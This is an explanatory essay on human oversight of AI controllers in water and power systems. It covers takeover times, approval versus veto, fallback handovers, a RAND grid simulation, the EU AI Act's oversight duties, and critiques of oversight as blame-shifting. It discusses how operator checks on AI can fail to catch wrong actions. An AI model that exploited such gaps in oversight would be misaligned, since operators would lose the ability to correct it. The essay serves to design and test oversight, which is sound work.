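This exceeds 97 percent only when r is above about 93 percent. With an aid that catches 90 percent, these students would do slightly worse than with no aid. Trained operators would have different figures, but a water company could measure both figures for its own operators in a simulator before buying an alarm assistant.

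Too many alerts also overwhelm operators. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. That is one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken 10 seconds to assess, the two together could have dealt with fewer than half of them. An AI that summarises alarms could help a great deal, provided it doesn't leave out an important one.

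Takeover times vary widely between people. Eriksson and Stanton (2017, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 5 when they had nothing else to do. If the level in the balancing tank rises by 2 centimetres a second, it will rise 10 centimetres during a 5-second takeover and 52 during a 26-second one. A designer who plans for the median operator will leave too little margin for the slowest, who may also have to diagnose the fault first.

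In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to gain when people alone outperformed the AI. A dispatcher who took the 8:40 telephone call about line 12 has this kind of advantage over the agent. But these averages are weak evidence about rare, dangerous errors, which are the main reason to keep an operator.

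### When many operators have AI

A grid has many operators, and each one's actions change the conditions for the rest. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, simulates this. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, uses programs for all the operators. Some run generators and choose how much power to produce. The others, called load aggregators, choose how much to take for their customers. Every operator loses heavily if production and consumption don't match.

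In each of 1,000 rounds, the simulation picks an operator at random. Unless a network fault has cut that operator off, it chooses an action a with probability

P(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′)),

where u(a) is the operator's payoff, the sum covers all its available actions, and T determines how strongly it favours the best one. A bad action is unlikely but always possible.

The researchers defined "having AI" in four ways: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, half the risk of losing the network connection, and a higher T. They tested each definition separately, with 50 runs for each setting and between 1 and 12 AI-enabled operators of each type. Only the wider choice of actions caused trouble. In that test, operators with AI could choose any action, while those without it could choose only actions close to their current one. With a few AI-enabled operators, the sum of everyone's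 payoffs settled at around −15,000, close to the best possible. As the number of AI-enabled operators grew, more runs fell towards a stable level of about −4.5 million.

In the model, operators without AI had fewer options, and Tapia and colleagues think this steadied the grid. For example, an operator who can change a generator's output of 100 megawatts by only 5 makes small mistakes, which the next operator can correct. If an operator with a free choice drops that output to zero by mistake, neighbours who move in steps of 5 megawatts need 20 turns to fill the gap. RAND's summary for general readers says that operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' unexpected moves, but the model doesn't represent whether operators understand a move.

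The baseline runs support this explanation. Every operator in them had the full choice of actions and none counted as having AI, yet some runs fell to the same low level and never recovered. So the cause was that operators had room to make large mistakes, with or without AI. Limiting all operators to nearby actions prevented the falls, but the total settled at about −970,000, well below the best mixed grids.

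The simulations are a weak guide to a real grid. The model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and the team could not fully reproduce the published results it started from. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the best-performing grid had three or six AI-enabled operators of each type. It recommends human oversight, but the simulations did not test this because no simulated operator had an overseer. The simulations more directly support limiting how far an AI may move its plant in one step, as the water company did when it let the learned controller change the flow by only 20 litres per second.

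### Four forms of authority

An operator can approve each action, supervise with a veto, set limits in advance, or run the plant by hand. These forms differ in what the operator must know and when:

| Form of authority | What the operator must know | When the operator needs time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The proposal, its likely effect, and current readings that don't come from the AI | Before every command |
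| Supervision with a veto | What the AI is doing, what would be abnormal, and how to reverse it | Between the first sign of trouble and the harm |
| Limits set in advance | The plant's worst cases and how fast it can change | Weeks or months before the event |
| Full manual control | The state of the whole plant, plus recent practice in running it | Continuously |

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) recommend different forms of human oversight for different tasks. They would require a person to approve the AI's actions when it restores service or reconfigures a network, because an error can do major harm. For steady operation and predictive maintenance, they would have a person supervise the AI and be able to veto its actions. They would leave millisecond balancing to automation with predefined constraints and a fallback. In a crisis, they want people to set the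 goals and limits, because the choices involve political and ethical trade-offs.

A single event can require several of these modes. After a sudden loss of generation, preset relays act first. Over the next half hour, operators approve switching actions. If the shortage lasts, somebody has to decide which districts lose power. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes or run several at once, so everyone in the control room needs to know which mode applies to which equipment.

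Approval and veto can look alike on a screen, but when a busy operator doesn't respond, a proposed action waits under approval and goes ahead under a veto. Suppose the AI makes 200 proposals a day, two of them wrong, and the operator recognises half of the wrong ones they read. If the operator reads every proposal before approving it, one wrong action a day gets through. If the operator reads only 60 percent of proposals before the veto expires, an average of 1.4 get through. A veto is also little use against irreversible actions, such as an overdose of chlorine that has already entered the water main.

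Approval can become a habit. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision adds only a "veneer" of oversight to an automated process. A 99 percent approval rate doesn't show whether an operator is approving out of habit, because good proposals could produce the same rate.

A company could measure how often operators catch wrong proposals by mixing in some that it knows to be wrong and having software block any that the operator accepts. If operators reject 12 of 20, they probably catch between 36 and 81 percent of such errors. That range is wide, but it is much better evidence than the approval rate.

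Limits set in advance require no action from the operator during the event. They can fail in cases nobody foresaw, so somebody must have the authority to tighten them quickly. Loosening them should take longer and require a second person, because an operator under pressure may want to loosen them just when they are needed.

Full manual control rarely means doing everything by hand. No person can balance a grid's frequency from second to second, so when operators take the AI off a grid, they choose the settings themselves and rely on conventional regulators and relays for the rest.

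### Why switching it off is only the beginning

"Switch it off" might refer to the plant or to the AI. Switching off a water system cuts the supply to homes and hospitals, and the loss of pressure can let contaminated groundwater into the pipes. Switching off a grid causes a blackout, and restarting it can take many hours because most power stations need outside electricity to start.

If the operator switches off only the AI, something else has to control the pump immediately. Holding the AI's last command is safe only while nothing changes. Suppose the balancing tank stands at 4 metres, with 100 litres per second flowing in and out. If the outflow then falls to 50 litres per second, the water reaches the brim in 100 seconds.

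Handing control to the PLC is better, but the AI may have left the plant in a state the PLC was not set up for. An optimiser that fills the hilltop tank at night might leave it at 3 metres in the evening. With its usual setpoint of 4 metres, the PLC would command 300 litres per second, more than the pipe can carry. If the town were drawing 150 litres per second, the pump would run at its maximum of 220 for about 48 minutes. To avoid this jump, an engineer can start the PLC with a setpoint of 3.25 metres, which makes its first command 150 litres per second, and then raise the setpoint gradually.

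The fallback must also be able to handle the current load. If an AI lets a grid company run its lines at 95 percent of their limits, and conventional operation is safe only up to 85, the company can't return to conventional operation without first reducing the flows, which may mean cutting off customers. The Simplex architecture also requires a fallback that can take over from the current operating state. A fallback can gradually become inadequate as a utility connects new customers or retires a spare pump that the AI seems not to need.

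CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to have a way to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their incident plans. They also recommend contracts that let the operator disable a vendor's AI features. A stop command that must pass through the vendor's cloud service may fail if that service fails. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification that covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it, and verify that they can do so.

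Verifying that operators can take over from the AI requires practice handovers. If 30 in a row succeed, the chance of failure in similar conditions is below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At one handover a month, this would take two and a half years, and each of ten operators would get a turn every ten months. If each drill lasts a day, the company gives up about a thirtieth of the AI's savings, so a saving of 9 percent falls to 8.7 percent.

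Drills on quiet days reveal little about how operators would perform in a storm. To test that, the company needs a simulator that starts from the difficult states in which the AI might leave the plant, with alarms sounding, a telephone ringing, and the AI's displays switched off. The company should count a drill as successful only if the operators also find the right readings without the AI's help.

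### What the law and the regulators require

The most specific legal duty is in the European Union's AI Act. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. A controller that could empty the town's tank might well qualify, but a tool that only forecasts electricity prices probably would not. Companies and regulators will have to settle many cases in between.

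Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

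The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not require a person to approve every action, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that it permits fully automated operation. The stop requirement is sensible because it requires the system to halt in a safe state, but a grid company still has to work out what that state is.

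These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 is voluntary, though agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also back it. The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models tend to produce plausible but false information, which could lead an operator to damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. They propose sending an advisory system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For an AI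 that directly updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person must step in. They hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools those humans use.

American grid regulation so far deals more with AI's electricity use than with AI's role in controlling the grid. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes proposed standards that would cover computing loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. In mid-October 2026, they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. They would not cover an agent that advises a control room and uses hardly any power. NERC's existing standards require certified people in the positions that run the grid in real time, so an agent can't simply replace an operator.

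Guidance on AI in control rooms is coming from a voluntary project. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the Electric Power Research Institute is developing a shared framework of failure modes, autonomy levels and guardrails, with templates for documenting risks and an open-source assessment tool. NERC and the grid coordinators MISO and PJM are among more than 25 founding members. RAND's researchers want regulators to require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. That seems a modest request, since a regulator can't judge whether operators are overseeing AI systems it doesn't know about.

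Nuclear regulators are also still setting out principles for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 ranks uses by autonomy, from systems that assist human decisions to systems that decide without human intervention. The commission expects to scrutinize the higher levels more closely. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published non-binding considerations for developers of nuclear AI, covering both human factors and software.

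### Whether required oversight only moves the blame

Critics argue that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He argued that the policies make faulty systems look safe and shift responsibility from the institutions that chose the systems to the staff who use them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

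In the line 12 case, suppose a storm leaves the operator 90 seconds for each proposal. The agent misses the postponement, the operator presses "approve", and the neighbouring line fails. Because the record shows a human decision, the failure may be reported as operator error. The grid company could have checked line status automatically or hired a second operator, but an approval button was cheaper. If the law accepts the button, it also protected the company just as well.

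Defenders of oversight largely accept this criticism of bad designs. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They say oversight needs named and trained people, enough time, clear responsibilities, and technology that helps people detect errors. They also divide the work among operators, who deal with individual outputs, developers, who look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and compliance officers, who enforce the rules. In the line 12 case, developers who saw the agent miss three postponements in a month should fix the agent rather than rely on the operator to catch a fourth.

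Manheim and Homewood put the burden of proof on whoever deploys the system. They accept that a person in the loop can provide real control, but only if the system is designed for it and the deployer gives a substantive argument that it works. They separate control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly detects and corrects them afterwards. Reviewing last month's logs is useful oversight, but a company should not count it as a way to stop the next wrong command. They also want companies to acknowledge where no existing method is sufficient.

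Green's own proposal is close to this. He would have an institution justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it before relying on them to do so. The remaining disagreement is about how often anyone can meet such conditions. The critics have the stronger argument for now, because a list of conditions is not evidence that meeting them reduces harm, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective.

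But this is a reason to test oversight in each plant, not to remove the operator. People sometimes catch what the automation misses, as someone did at Davis-Besse. A company can measure how often its operators do this by planting errors and running takeover drills under realistic time pressure. If operators reject most of the wrong proposals in the time available, the approval step is worth the delay. If they don't, managers know that the approval step protects nobody, and they, rather than the operator, are responsible if the plant still depends on it.
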